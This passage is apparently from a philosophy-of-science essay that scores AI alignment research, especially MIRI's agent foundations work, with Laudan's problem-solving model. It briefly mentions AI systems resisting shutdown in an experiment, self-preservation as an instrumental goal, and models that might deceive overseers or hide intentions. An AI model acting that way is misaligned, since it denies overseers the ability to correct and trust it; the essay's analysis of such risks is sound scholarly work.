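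Aristotle also distinguished what is necessary in any case from what is necessary to achieve some end, which he called hypothetical necessity. A house, for example, requires bricks and beams. According to Fourie, instrumental goals arise in the same way. If people give a system a long-term end in a place where resources are scarce, acquiring resources becomes a condition of success, although no designer asked for it. Other cases are accidents, in which independent causes happen to meet. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to market for vegetables and runs into someone who owes him money.

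Fourie concludes that instrumental goals are features of complex artefacts, and that people can manage these goals but not remove them. One suggestion is to shorten the period over which a system plans, so that it needs fewer resources.

This suggestion reveals a problem with the conclusion, because hypothetical necessity is conditional and disappears along with the end that created it. Designers who shorten a system's planning horizon eliminate some of its instrumental goals. Thornley's and Hudson's designs are meant to do the same, through preferences or rewards under which avoiding shutdown no longer serves the agent's end. Nothing in Aristotle shows that these designs must fail. The contrast between features and failures isn't sharp either, since rust is a natural feature of iron and engineers still paint bridges to prevent it.

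"Necessary" is also too strong for most instrumental goals. An agent that has to fetch something needs to keep running until it has fetched it, so the comparison with bricks is fair in that case. Seizing a power station might make success slightly more certain, but success doesn't require it. The argument therefore supports a modest kind of self-preservation much better than it supports the power-seeking that alignment researchers fear most.

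It is also unclear whether people always impose the end. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, nobody intended the network to pursue red things. Fourie could call this an accident, but then accidents would account for some of the most worrying cases, and hypothetical necessity would explain only what follows once a system has the wrong end.

The tension between Fourie's worldview and the engineers' hope of removing instrumental goals is again one of implausibility. A worldview creates a conceptual problem only if it is well founded, and much of Aristotle's physics is not. The part Fourie uses is still well founded, because it amounts to the claim that ends require means. Alignment researchers already accept this claim, so the reinterpretation has mostly changed what the disagreement is about. People who used to argue about whether to eliminate instrumental goals can now argue about which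 ends to impose, a question designers can at least act on.

### Competing aims under one name

People with different worldviews also use the word "alignment" for different things. Jha and colleagues describe three ideals:

- *Task reliability:* the system does what its developers or users want it to do.
- *Social judiciousness:* the system, as people actually use it, does not create or worsen harmful trends in society.
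- *Takeover avoidance:* the system does not optimize for undesirable effects in the world, as a future superhuman system might.

A change to an AI system can serve one ideal and damage another. A recommender system that maximizes clicks does what its developers want but may increase addiction or polarization. Training a chatbot to invent fewer facts reduces misinformation, but people who fear an AI takeover may object to making models more competent in this way without specific precautions, because some of the same abilities could help a misaligned model deceive its overseers. Training a model to avoid reasoning that looks offensive may teach it to hide its intentions.

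Jha and colleagues conclude that no single ideal can unite the three. They say the ideals exclude one another like "red all over" and "green all over", rather than merely differing like "red" and "square". But the examples show only that some methods of pursuing one ideal set back another, so the ideals compete for methods and effort without contradicting one another. A drug may help the heart and harm the liver, but a person can still have a healthy heart and a healthy liver, and "health" covers both. Similarly, a system could be reliable, good for society and no threat to human control. Jha and colleagues also say that filtering the training data may help with both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness, with minimal loss of the capabilities that matter for task reliability.

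They are more convincing about where the disagreement comes from. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it low priority must generally think it unlikely. That is a disagreement about facts, even if values influence how people judge speculative evidence. Splitting "alignment" into three terms ends quarrels caused by each side using the word differently, but it doesn't show which ideal deserves the most effort. It does make part of the disagreement measurable. Jha and colleagues propose testing how often changes that make a model invent fewer facts also improve the abilities it would need for scheming.

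## How Laudan's scoring rule treats the solving of conceptual problems

Laudan proposed a way to weigh conceptual problems against empirical ones. To find a theory's problem-solving effectiveness, we add up the empirical problems it has solved, each weighted by its importance, then subtract its weighted anomalies and conceptual problems. Koertge describes this as giving theories plus marks and minus points. As a formula, a theory's effectiveness *E* is

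*E* = Σ *w*(solved empirical problems) − Σ *w*(anomalies) − Σ *w*(conceptual problems)

where *w* is the weight of each problem. A change to a theory is progress if it raises *E*.

Laudan gave guidelines for weighting problems but no numerical weights. According to Moser, an empirical problem matters more if a rival theory has solved it, if it has been an anomaly for some theory, if it concerns basic processes that underlie others, or if any solution to it would also solve a narrower problem. An anomaly is more serious the further the theory's prediction is from the observation, and the longer the theory has failed to resolve it. For example, Newton's theory mispredicted the slow turning of Mercury's orbit by only about 43 seconds of arc a century, but astronomers had puzzled over the discrepancy for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it in 1915.

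Laudan's 1977 book gives similar guides for weighing conceptual problems. A contradiction is worse than an implausibility, a conflict with a well-established theory is worse than a conflict with a doubtful one, and old problems are worse than new ones. A problem that all competing theories share makes little difference to the choice between them.

In 1981, Laudan admitted that he still had no unambiguous way to weight problems, or even to decide where one problem ends and another begins. He called his account a sketch of a model. So nobody can calculate a real score for Newtonian mechanics, but made-up numbers can show how the rule works.

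### A worked example

Suppose every problem has a weight of 1, and a theory has solved three empirical problems but has two anomalies and four conceptual problems.

| Stage | Solved | Anomalies | Conceptual problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 4 | −3 |
| After researchers clarify two concepts | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| After someone then exposes a new inconsistency | 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 |

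The theory gains two points from clarification without anyone predicting or observing anything. But clarification can only remove debits. If researchers removed every conceptual problem, the score would be 1, and it could rise further only if the theory solved more empirical problems. Laudan's formula does not count the more positive kinds of conceptual gain that Whitt looked for.

Solving an empirical problem also helps a theory more than removing a conceptual one, even when the two kinds of problem have equal weight. If the theory solves a problem that nobody had solved before, it gains a point, and each rival loses a point because the problem becomes an anomaly for it. If the theory solves one of its own anomalies, it gains a point for the solution and no longer loses one for the anomaly. Either way, its lead over each rival improves by two points, whereas removing a conceptual problem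 improves it by one. Laudan thought conceptual problems were at least as important as empirical ones, so he would have to give them about twice the weight for the formula to reflect his view.

The last row of the table is odd because the theory's score falls when someone learns something important about it. By this measure, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues made the theory of corrigible agents worse when they showed that its requirements conflict. We could reply that the conflict was already there, so the theory's score was never really as high as −1. But then nobody would know a theory's score at any given time, and Laudan wanted a measure that scientists could actually use. It seems better to accept that the formula rates theories, not researchers, and that a researcher can do valuable work by lowering a theory's score. Yafeng Shan's later revision of Laudan's account rates such work more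 favourably, because it counts defining problems as well as solving them.

Laudan himself thought an inconsistency could lower a theory's score by much more than one point. The philosopher Gary Gutting had suggested that only people who want true theories can object to inconsistent ones. Laudan answered that an inconsistent theory entails every statement, so it always has as many anomalies as solved problems. Replacing one inconsistent theory with another is therefore never progress. In the example, this would cancel the credit for all three solved problems. The argument relies on the ordinary sense of "anomaly", an observation that contradicts a theory. In Laudan's own sense, a theory that entails everything has solved every problem and has no anomalies.

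Scientists often work around an inconsistency. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom used classical physics to calculate the electron's orbit, but included the assumption, contrary to classical physics, that the orbiting electron does not radiate its energy away. Physicists avoided the inferences that would have led to contradictions, and the model explained the spectrum of hydrogen. Losing all credit is therefore too large a penalty for an inconsistency, though one point may be too small.

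### A theory that claims nothing

A theory that makes no claims has solved no problems, contradicts nothing and contains no vague terms. Its score seems to be 0, which is better than every score in the table. A scientist who followed the rule literally would do best to give up the theory and say nothing.

Laudan's definition of an anomaly prevents this, because it includes every problem that a rival has solved. The theory in the example has solved three problems, and other theories must have solved the two that count as its anomalies. So all five are anomalies for the empty theory, which scores −5.

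Suppose a theory has solved *S* empirical problems and has *A* anomalies and *C* conceptual problems. With equal weights, its score is *S* − *A* − *C*, and the empty theory's score is −(*S* + *A*). The theory therefore scores higher than the empty theory whenever 2*S* is greater than *C*. In the example, 2*S* is 6 and *C* is 4, so the theory scores higher.

This protection disappears when a theory has solved no empirical problems. If *S* is 0, a single conceptual problem makes the theory score lower than saying nothing, and clarification can at best make the two scores equal. Much theoretical work on alignment is in this position because it concerns systems that nobody has built.

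A research tradition has to make some assumptions about what exists and how to study it, so one could also say that a theory that claims nothing is not a rival. This would not exclude a theory that claims very little. Researchers can raise a score by withdrawing claims that cause conceptual problems, provided those claims were not needed to solve any empirical problem. For instance, Thornley's conditions for a shutdownable agent leave out the requirement that the agent repair its safety measures. Leaving it out makes a conflict easier to avoid and does not lower the score under Laudan's formula, because the requirement never explained an observation. Since Laudan rejected Popper's demand for growing content, he needs some other way to distinguish clarifying a theory from withdrawing its claims. One could count against a tradition each task that its researchers set themselves and then abandoned,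 but Laudan's formula does not include this.

### The theories of acids again

Akeroyd's example from chemistry in *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* also has counting problems. If the two theories of acids differ only in the conceptual problems he counted, Liebig's theory scores −3 and Lavoisier's scores −1, so by Laudan's rule the chemists who preferred Liebig's theory chose wrongly.

But Lavoisier's one problem, the acids that contain no oxygen, looks more like an empirical problem that Liebig had solved. If we reclassify it, Lavoisier is still ahead, because Liebig's score is 1 − 3 = −2 and Lavoisier's stays at −1, with the acids now counted as an anomaly.

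However, there are four familiar acids of this kind: hydrofluoric, hydrochloric, hydrobromic and hydriodic. If each counts as a separate problem, Liebig scores 4 − 3 = 1 and Lavoisier scores −4. Alternatively, we could treat the four as one problem and give it extra weight because it is general. Liebig then scores higher if the weight is more than 1.5. None of these calculations includes the other problems that either theory had solved.

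Akeroyd's case therefore doesn't refute Laudan, but if we can reverse the result by counting four acids as one, hardly any episode in the history of science could count against his rule. Laudan's admission about individuating problems is much more damaging here than he made it sound, because the way we count problems affects the order of the scores as well as their size.

The same difficulty arises in alignment. Yudkowsky, Demski and Flint each need a baseline to say how much a system optimizes. We could call this one conceptual problem, because all three definitions need a comparison, or three, because each needs a different comparison. A rule for choosing Flint's variables would remove one debit if we count three problems, but perhaps none if we count only one.

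Akeroyd adds that the modern Lux–Flood classification has revived the conceptual merits of Lavoisier's scheme. Lux–Flood defines an acid as a substance that accepts oxide ions, so oxygen is central again. For Laudan, this could not show that chemists in 1850 were wrong to prefer Liebig, since they had to judge by the arguments available to them. But it suggests that a good concept can outlast the theory that introduced it, and scoring theories one at a time will not capture this.

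### Solutions that come too easily

The credit side of the formula also has difficulties. In *Some Problems about Solving Problems*, the British philosopher D. H. Mellor (1981) had doubts about what Laudan meant by a solution. He noted that, for Laudan, theories provide the solutions to scientific problems, and objected that people now use the word "theory" too loosely for this to distinguish scientific problems from others. Laudan replied that no such distinction was needed, because what matters is whether a claim is well founded.

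Mellor also asked why anyone who doesn't seek true theories should care what a theory entails, since entailment only passes on truth. Laudan answered that sentences can entail one another as long as they are true or false, whether or not we know which. This is correct, but it explains only how a false theory can entail something, not why we should give the theory credit for doing so.

Koertge asked whether an almanac solves the problem of when the moon will be full. It does entail the dates. Laudan's 1977 definition requires a theory to function "significantly" in the inference, which might exclude the almanac, but he never said how much a theory must contribute to the inference to count as significant.

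The expected-utility model of agents shows how much depends on what counts as a solution. We can make up a utility function for a rolling stone that rewards only the path the stone actually took. The claim that the stone maximizes this function then entails that path. If this counts as a solution, the model can solve any problem about the behaviour of anything, and its score has no upper limit.

Laudan could reply that the explanation is circular, because we had to know the path before we could write down the function. Circularity is an internal conceptual problem, so the penalty for it would cancel the credit for the solution. This is a good answer, and it shows that the formula's low standard for solutions would be unworkable without a penalty for conceptual problems. But the answer also assumes that we can recognize a circular explanation, and we can't do that by checking entailment alone.

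Moser had a related worry about makeshift additions to theories. Laudan's rule approves of any addition that raises a theory's score, however narrow its purpose, and Moser thought this ignored the importance that modern science gives to simplicity. In the nineteenth century, Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and later did the same for Mercury. Astronomers found the first planet, Neptune, but the second, Vulcan, does not exist. The two proposals looked equally makeshift at the time, so Laudan had some reason not to reject such additions in advance.

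Astronomers could use telescopes to check whether Neptune and Vulcan existed. An addition to a definition is harder to check. No observation could show, for example, that Orseau and colleagues should double the penalty on complicated goals rather than triple it.

### Moser's circle

Moser mainly objected that Laudan's account is inconsistent, or at least circular, because it bases rational choice on progress but needs standards of rationality to determine which solutions are adequate. We would then need to know what is rational before we could calculate the score we would use to judge it.

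Moser considered two ways Laudan could avoid the problem. He could give up the idea that rationality depends on progress, but this was the book's main innovation. Or he could stop requiring standards of adequacy, but then it is unclear what he would mean by an adequate solution.

Laudan's reply to Mellor and Koertge, published ten years before Moser's article, points toward the second way out. If entailment is enough for a solution, we need to ask about quality only when we compare whole theories by their scores. Because entailment is a matter of logic, we can then count solved empirical problems without any theory of rationality, which removes the circularity.

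It is broken only for empirical problems, however, because no test like entailment can decide whether someone has removed a conceptual problem. We have to judge how much vagueness is acceptable before we can say that a definition of "goal" is no longer too vague, and how well founded a philosophical doctrine is before we can say that a conflict with it no longer matters. These judgments depend on the standards of rationality that Moser said Laudan could not do without. The charge is therefore strongest against the formula's treatment of conceptual problems, which is the part that matters most for deconfusion.

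Laudan could also appeal to our shared judgments about particular episodes in the history of science. Koertge reports that he thought we should choose among theories of rationality by how well they fit these judgments. Standards drawn from them would be independent of the scores, so they could settle when a conceptual problem is solved. Moser could fairly object that rationality would then no longer depend on progress alone. Applying this approach to alignment is also difficult in practice, because people who disagree about whether deconfusion is worthwhile have no stock of agreed examples. This is presumably why Soares took his examples from mathematics and physics.

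### Whose conceptual problems they are

Before we score any work on alignment, we have to decide which theory the score belongs to. Akeroyd points out that the last paragraph of Laudan's book seems to extend the model from global theories to subtheories and auxiliary hypotheses, so we can keep a score at almost any level. Alignment has at least three candidate theories, and the same clarification affects each differently.

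The expected-utility model of agents is the most conventional theory of the three. It has solved some empirical problems. In 1738, for example, Daniel Bernoulli used an early version to explain why a merchant might sensibly pay more than the average loss to insure a cargo. It also has anomalies in Laudan's sense. People often give up a better gamble for a certain gain in ways that the model rules out, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory explains this. Its conceptual problems include logical omniscience and the ease with which some utility function can be fitted to any behaviour. Because the model has solved empirical problems, resolving these conceptual ones could leave it with a respectable score. But the empirical problems it has solved are about people, and it is an open question whether that success is evidence about AI systems.

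The argument for AI risk, which predicts that capable systems will gather resources and resist shutdown, is in a weaker position. When Koertge asked how Laudan could count solved problems if every theory solves infinitely many, he replied that only situations people have already observed count. The argument therefore gets no credit yet for its claims about future systems. Observations of current systems could help. The models that resisted shutdown in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment behaved much as the argument leads people to expect. But the argument doesn't entail which models would resist, so by Laudan's test it has not solved the problem. Until it solves an empirical problem, a clearer concept of "goal" can make its score less negative but can't raise it above zero.

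This would be a bad reason to ignore the argument. People who suspect a gas leak investigate before their theory of the leak has a good record. Laudan's score measures what a theory has achieved, not what is at stake if it is right, and anyone deciding how much effort to put into investigating a possible danger needs to consider both.

The last candidate is MIRI's agent foundations programme, which fits Laudan's description of a research tradition. Its members assume that an agent is part of the world it reasons about, and they study agents mainly with mathematics. MIRI's Rob Bensinger, quoted in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim 2022), says the researchers look for cases where the usual formal models of agents fail and try to generalize the models to cover them.

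But if MIRI's researchers repair a defect in the expected-utility model, the repair removes a debit from that model's score. Laudan's formula gives a tradition no credit for removing conceptual problems from someone else's theory. A programme that only deconfused other people's concepts could therefore succeed for decades and still have a score of zero.

The most natural solution is to treat agent foundations as a branch of the older tradition of formal work on rational agents, so that the repairs count for the tradition as a whole. Bensinger seems to have seen it this way. In another remark that Rice and Manheim quote, he described the puzzles of decision theory as "holes or anomalies" in our best understanding of good reasoning. However, Moser noticed that Laudan was unclear about when scientists leave a tradition. In one place Laudan allowed a tradition to have contradictory formulations,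 and in another he said that anyone who breaks with its account of what exists has left it. MIRI's researchers later developed a framework that no longer takes the division between agent and environment as given. Whether this means they left the tradition depends on which of Laudan's statements we follow.

This solution does not work for every concept. The vagueness of "optimization" and "goal" does little harm to economists who use expected utility, but it does harm the argument for AI risk. Work on those concepts therefore has to count toward that argument, which has few credits to build on.

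### What MIRI had achieved by 2018

A young tradition may have a low score and still deserve attention if the score is rising fast. Laudan distinguished a tradition's general progress, the difference in score between its oldest and newest theories, from its rate of progress over a given period. His rule for pursuit depends only on the rate. Suppose an established tradition rises from 40 to 42 in ten years, while a new one rises from −3 to −1 in two. It is rational to accept the established tradition and work on the new one, even if all the new one's gains came from clarification.

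These gains cannot continue forever. The new tradition in the example can gain only two more points from clarification, after which it has to solve an empirical problem to progress further. New definitions often bring new conceptual problems, so its members may keep clarifying for much longer without raising the score.

In 2018, Soares listed what he considered MIRI's contributions to conceptual progress. Two were the general insights that accidents with advanced AI are an important risk and that an aligned AI is at least possible in theory. For the second, he cited the "Gandhi argument". Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would judge the change by the goals he has now, and an agent will normally refuse to have its goals changed for the same reason.

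Other items were early statements of problems, such as corrigibility and the Löbian obstacle. The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent that relies on formal proof wants to build a successor that reasons in the same way. By Löb's theorem, the agent cannot in general prove that whatever its successor proves is true, so it has trouble justifying its trust in a successor at least as capable as itself.

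The list also included new theories, such as timeless decision theory and logical induction, and smaller results. One of these results concerned the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. MIRI's researchers had found programs that read each other's code and cooperate when they can prove that the other will cooperate.

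None of these items is a solved empirical problem in Laudan's sense. The problem statements exposed conceptual problems that count against existing theories. Logical induction removed one of these, the contradiction between ideal probability and what computers can do. The result about cooperating programs is a theorem and explains no observation. Timeless decision theory was meant to remove paradoxes from older theories, but philosophers can raise new problems for it in turn. All of this is real intellectual work, but Laudan's formula gives no clear total for it.

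Soares said part of the difficulty is that a solution to a confusion usually sounds obvious once stated, which makes it hard to present as an achievement. He also apologized for how poorly his papers had explained what he had been confused about beforehand. Measuring a tradition's rate of progress requires knowing where it started as well as where it is now, and these papers leave out the starting point.

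MIRI also decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private unless there was a specific reason to release them. For example, Soares said he had solved the original version of the problem about successors but gave no firm date for a paper. A private solution does not remove a problem from a theory that other people hold, and outsiders could not judge how fast MIRI was progressing. The policy may still have been sensible, since Soares feared that some insights would help people build dangerous systems.

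### The changes of 2020 and 2024

In 2018, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research directions the institute had begun in 2017 to die out soon. But in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he reported that the work he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It had aimed at new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a mistake in the underlying theory. Under Laudan's rule, only the last of these would count against the theory.

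This failure concerned only the part of MIRI's conceptual research that began in 2017. The same update described two other lines of work as especially interesting. In Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how we divide up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration. Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism made learning theory applicable to many problems that had seemed incompatible with it. If so, it removed external conceptual problems, the kind of gain that Laudan's account recognizes best.

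Another reason Soares gave was that the work was moving too slowly, given how soon MIRI's leaders thought human-level AI might arrive. This reason has no counterpart in Laudan, who compares a tradition's rate of progress with its rivals' rates. Soares compared it with a deadline, which even the fastest tradition could miss. MIRI's leaders remained just as pessimistic about most of the alternatives.

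The same concern led to larger changes in 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy had become the institute's top priority because its leaders increasingly doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had become pessimistic about such work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI praised the team's results and had considered reorienting the team or keeping it as a separately funded group.

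These decisions are good evidence that people who understood the programme well, and had strong reasons to hope it would succeed, thought it was too slow, but they are poor evidence about whether its concepts were sound. Nobody at MIRI withdrew the theorems about logical induction, and work can clarify a concept even if it comes too late to help with AI.

### What the work would have to produce

Critics and supporters of the programme often had different outcomes in mind. Rice and Manheim complained that explanations of how the research would make AI safer had been vague, and separated four of them:

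- *Incidental utility:* the research improves our understanding of some relevant topics, whether or not it deserves priority.
- *Deconfusion:* alignment is hopeless while people are so confused about agency, and becoming less confused will help even without a precise final theory.
- *Precise specification:* researchers can find a theory of rational agency exact enough to build at least one advanced system that they understand.
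- *Prediction:* researchers can find a theory exact enough to say roughly what any advanced system will do, including one that somebody else built by opaque methods.

Incidental utility and deconfusion could succeed just by removing conceptual problems, which Laudan's rule counts against a theory. Precise specification and prediction would also add solved empirical problems, which the rule counts in a theory's favour. A theory that let engineers explain the behaviour of a working system would solve empirical problems by anyone's standards.

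Rice and Manheim found several people at MIRI who had argued for deconfusion and at least one, Demski, who thought precise specification possible. They found nobody there who argued for prediction, although John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, was pursuing it. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which in principle adds nothing to the laws of quantum mechanics but lets physicists predict things they could never calculate directly from those laws.

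The objections differ as well. Rohin Shah doubted that MIRI's theories would ever be precise enough to build further theories on, and thought imprecise ones would not help much with alignment. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out that even an exact theory can be useless in practice. His example was Solomonoff's ideal of prediction, which did not seem to apply to real AI systems. Others responded to the case for deconfusion by saying that experimental work on machine learning also makes people less confused.

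That last objection fits Laudan's rule for pursuit because both compare rivals. The researchers who studied the Sokoban network earned credits by explaining how a particular system plans, and they also removed some of the vagueness about what a mesa-optimizer might be. If such work regularly does both, it will progress faster than purely conceptual work, and the rule will favour it.

### Agent foundations in 2026

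Research on agent foundations has continued outside MIRI. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) still described concepts such as intelligence, agency and optimization as "fairly fuzzy and undertheorized". It counted only two papers under "safety by design", the heading that includes agent foundations. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which covers the whole field, lists ten papers on agent foundations and four more on tiling agents, which modify themselves or build successors without becoming misaligned. Designing such agents is the problem behind the Löbian obstacle, so part of Soares's 2018 list is still being studied. The review warns that its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

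The researchers also meet regularly. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for a conference on the mathematics of agency, the third in its series, to be held at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026 with about 35 places. The organizer, Iliad, listed decision theory, causality and logical induction among the topics. Iliad also planned a broader conference on mathematical approaches to alignment for August 2026, with 150 to 200 participants and agent foundations as one of the subjects.

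The number of papers and conferences measures a tradition's activity, and a tradition can be very active while its score stays the same. Laudan's rule doesn't make it irrational to keep working in such a tradition, because the rule is only that pursuing the tradition that is progressing fastest is always rational. To show that their tradition is progressing, its researchers would have to name the theories they are repairing, list the problems those theories had at the start, and say which ones are gone.

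## Recognizing conceptual progress without novel predictions

In 2018, Nate Soares conceded that the case for MIRI's results rested mostly on abstract arguments. He also quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who said that without the concept of deconfusion the institute's efforts would seem "mostly inane". Soares added that many people at MIRI had long-term models of which short-term feats indicate progress. Outsiders who did not share those models could not use them, so people who are not already persuaded need a standard they can apply themselves.

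Novel predictions can't be the standard for judging deconfusion research, because most of it makes none. Laudan did not consider such predictions essential. He listed surprising predictions, along with simplicity, analogies and the use of quantities, among the things scientists have valued more in some periods than in others. But he also required scientists to use the best methods of their time, so deconfusion researchers who do without predictions still need a method for judging their work and reasons to trust that method.

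### Novel cases

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, predictions gained special weight in a debate over how to defend scientific hypotheses. Some people pointed out that the hypotheses fit the known phenomena, and critics replied that someone can always adjust a hypothesis until it fits. John Herschel and William Whewell answered that some hypotheses also predict phenomena nobody has observed yet, and Whewell thought a theory could not get a surprising result right by chance.

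*State of the field*, a survey of the debate, reports that nobody seriously believes any more that only novel predictions support a theory. Those who still favour prediction think it gives more or better support than fitting known facts does. Like Lakatos in his later work, they count a known fact as novel if, roughly, scientists did not use it to build the theory.

This idea of novelty also works for definitions. Hubinger and colleagues wrote their definition of an optimizer with the bottle cap in mind, so it excludes bottle caps, as expected. A case they had not considered would be a better test. Flint's definition failed such a test when we described the billiard table by the speeds of the balls as well as their positions. The definition could have passed, so the case tested it even though nobody predicted an observation.

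### Carnap's standards for a better concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of how to improve a concept. He called the process explication, and used the term more specifically than Whewell did. To explicate a concept is to replace it with a more exact one that is useful for some theoretical purpose. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, explains the method with one of Carnap's examples. The everyday concept of a fish serves fishmongers well, but biologists needed a different one, so they replaced it with what Carnap called *piscis*, which in a simplified version means a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water.

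The process has two steps. We first work out which meaning of the old word we are interested in, usually by listing clear cases to which it does or does not apply. We then give explicit rules for using the new concept. Carnap judged the result by four criteria:

- *Similarity:* we can use the new concept in place of the old one in the contexts that matter.
- *Exactness:* the new concept is more exact than the old one.
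- *Fruitfulness:* we can state many laws or generalizations with the new concept.
- *Simplicity:* the rules for using the concept, and the laws that contain it, are simple. This matters mainly for choosing between concepts that do well on the other three criteria.

All four criteria are matters of degree, and several replacements for the same concept may be good enough, so it is pointless to ask which definition captures what optimization really is. Brun also argues, against many commentators, that Carnap did not require a formal language. The definition of *piscis*, for example, is in ordinary words.

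The criteria can conflict. People used to count whales as fish, but *piscis* excludes them. Biologists had good reason to accept this loss of similarity. Whales breathe air, are warm-blooded and nurse their young, so many generalizations about fish would be false if fish included whales.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, MEG, needs a similar justification. It is exact and fairly simple, but it gives a mouse that always runs away from the cheese the same score as a mouse that always runs toward it. Few people would expect that of a measure of how strongly a mouse pursues cheese. We could accept this result if important generalizations held for both mice. The most valuable one for alignment would be that agents with high scores tend to gather resources or resist shutdown, which is still untested.

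Brun notes that Carnap's method treats one concept at a time and proceeds in a straight line, but that in practice people improve several concepts together and go back to earlier steps. This happened in work on corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues wrote down five requirements, and it became clear only afterwards that "otherwise", in the last one, had two readings.

### Gains and losses outside Laudan's ledger

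Laudan's rule gives credit for removing conceptual problems. Whitt proposed three ways a theory can gain conceptually by becoming better equipped to solve empirical problems. Its users can fine-tune its concepts, borrow concepts from theories in other fields, or achieve greater consilience (covering facts from another field). In *Conceptual dimensions of theory appraisal*, Whitt also gave empirical research a crucial role in resolving conceptual problems, and thought Laudan had not.

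Akeroyd describes one of Whitt's criticisms of Laudan. Suppose a theory borrows useful concepts from another field, which solves some old conceptual problems but creates new ones of equal weight. The total weight of its conceptual problems does not change, so by Laudan's rule the theory has made no progress. Whitt thought the solved problems should still count as growth. Akeroyd reports that Laudan rebutted several of Whitt's criticisms in *Conceptual problems re-visited* (1988) but did not comment on this one.

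Deconfusion research often solves one conceptual problem and creates another. Logical induction borrowed prices and traders from economics and removed a contradiction between probability theory and the limits of computers, but it left open how to approximate an algorithm that nobody can run. It is hard to say whether the old problem outweighs the new one. Even if they weigh the same, it would be strange to conclude that Garrabrant and colleagues achieved nothing.

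*Ten Types of Scientific Progress* (Kukla, 1990) credits Laudan with drawing attention to conceptual work but identifies important omissions in his classification. One is work that improves a theory that had no conceptual problem. An example is Lagrange and Hamilton's reformulation of Newton's mechanics, which Soares cites as deconfusion. Newton's laws of motion did not contradict themselves, and the new versions had the same consequences, but they made many calculations far easier. Under Laudan's rule, this counts as progress only if somebody goes on to solve an empirical problem.

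Kukla counted work as an advance if it changes how much of some theoretical virtue a theory has, even if it reduces that virtue. He sorted advances by the virtue affected, the direction of the change, and whether the change comes from a logical invention, a logical discovery or an empirical discovery. By his standard, a proof that the requirements of corrigibility conflict is an advance because it is a logical discovery that lowers a theory's consistency, whereas under Laudan's rule the proof only lowers the theory's score.

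Taken literally, Kukla's principle also rewards someone who carelessly revises a theory and introduces a contradiction. We can avoid this by counting a loss only when it comes from discovering a defect the theory already had. With that restriction, the principle is the best of these proposals for work like Filan's, whose bottle cap example exposed a fault in several definitions without replacing them.

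The philosopher Yafeng Shan judges scientific progress by how useful practices are for defining problems as well as solving them. A practice is useful, roughly, if other people can repeat it and build on it to find and solve further problems. "Risks from Learned Optimization" did well by this standard. In 2019 it described a question about trained networks that nobody could yet answer, and Taufeeque and colleagues later used its terms to explain what they found in the Sokoban network. But a group can also define problems that interest only its own members, so it matters whether people outside the group take them up.

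### How biochemists judged Mitchell's theory

Akeroyd thought biochemists had kept scores of both Laudan's kind and Whitt's, and described a case from the 1960s and 1970s. Cells release energy from food by removing hydrogen atoms from it and passing them along a chain of enzymes to oxygen. The cells use this energy to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their other work. Biochemists wanted to know how the energy gets from the chain to the ATP. Most thought the enzymes first made some high-energy compound, which then reacted to produce ATP, but nobody could find the compound.

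In 1961 the British biochemist Peter Mitchell proposed that there was no such compound. According to his chemiosmotic hypothesis, the chain pushes protons across a membrane, and their flow back drives ATP production, much as water flowing through a dam drives a turbine. Part of his argument was conceptual. Biochemists generally assumed that chemical reactions cause substances to move across membranes. Mitchell pointed out that if reactions and movements are events in a sequence, movements can cause reactions too.

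Mitchell's hypothesis did well by Whitt's standards. It used ideas from physical chemistry that already explained how water and dissolved substances move in cells, and it covered photosynthesis in plants. It also created new problems, and Mitchell had to change many of its details when experiments contradicted them. According to Akeroyd, many of Mitchell's opponents kept a running score in Laudan's style, in which new problems cancelled solved ones. Others gave more weight to the problems that the hypothesis had recently solved, and came to support Mitchell.

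In 1975 Mitchell answered E. C. Slater's criticism of the weakest part of the hypothesis, its account of one section of the chain. He borrowed an idea from the rival theory and proposed a carrier molecule that would briefly become a highly reactive free radical. Nobody had detected this radical, and Mitchell derived no specific predictions from the proposal. Slater lost interest. Other biochemists modified the idea and derived predictions from it, and six years later Slater's own group found free radicals in that part of the chain.

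Both sides had by then proposed something that nobody had seen, but Akeroyd gives a good reason for treating them differently. The older theory's compound should have been plentiful enough to detect, and its supporters had been looking for it for twenty years. Mitchell's radical would have existed only in minute amounts, so the failure to detect it meant little. The same reasoning applies to definitions. Nobody has yet found a definition of optimization that works from a system's mechanism, but this counts against the project only to the extent that capable people have tried and could have been expected to succeed.

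Akeroyd's evidence for the two styles of scoring is weaker, because he seems to infer some biochemists' scores for the hypothesis from the side they took. Experiments also persuaded many of them. In 1966 André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe soaked chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis, in acid and then moved them to an alkaline solution. This created a difference in proton concentration across the membranes, and the chloroplasts made ATP in the dark, as Mitchell's hypothesis implied. The case therefore gives stronger support to the claim that conceptual merits affect which theories scientists pursue than to the claim that those merits can replace predictions when scientists decide what to accept.

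### Clear enough for what

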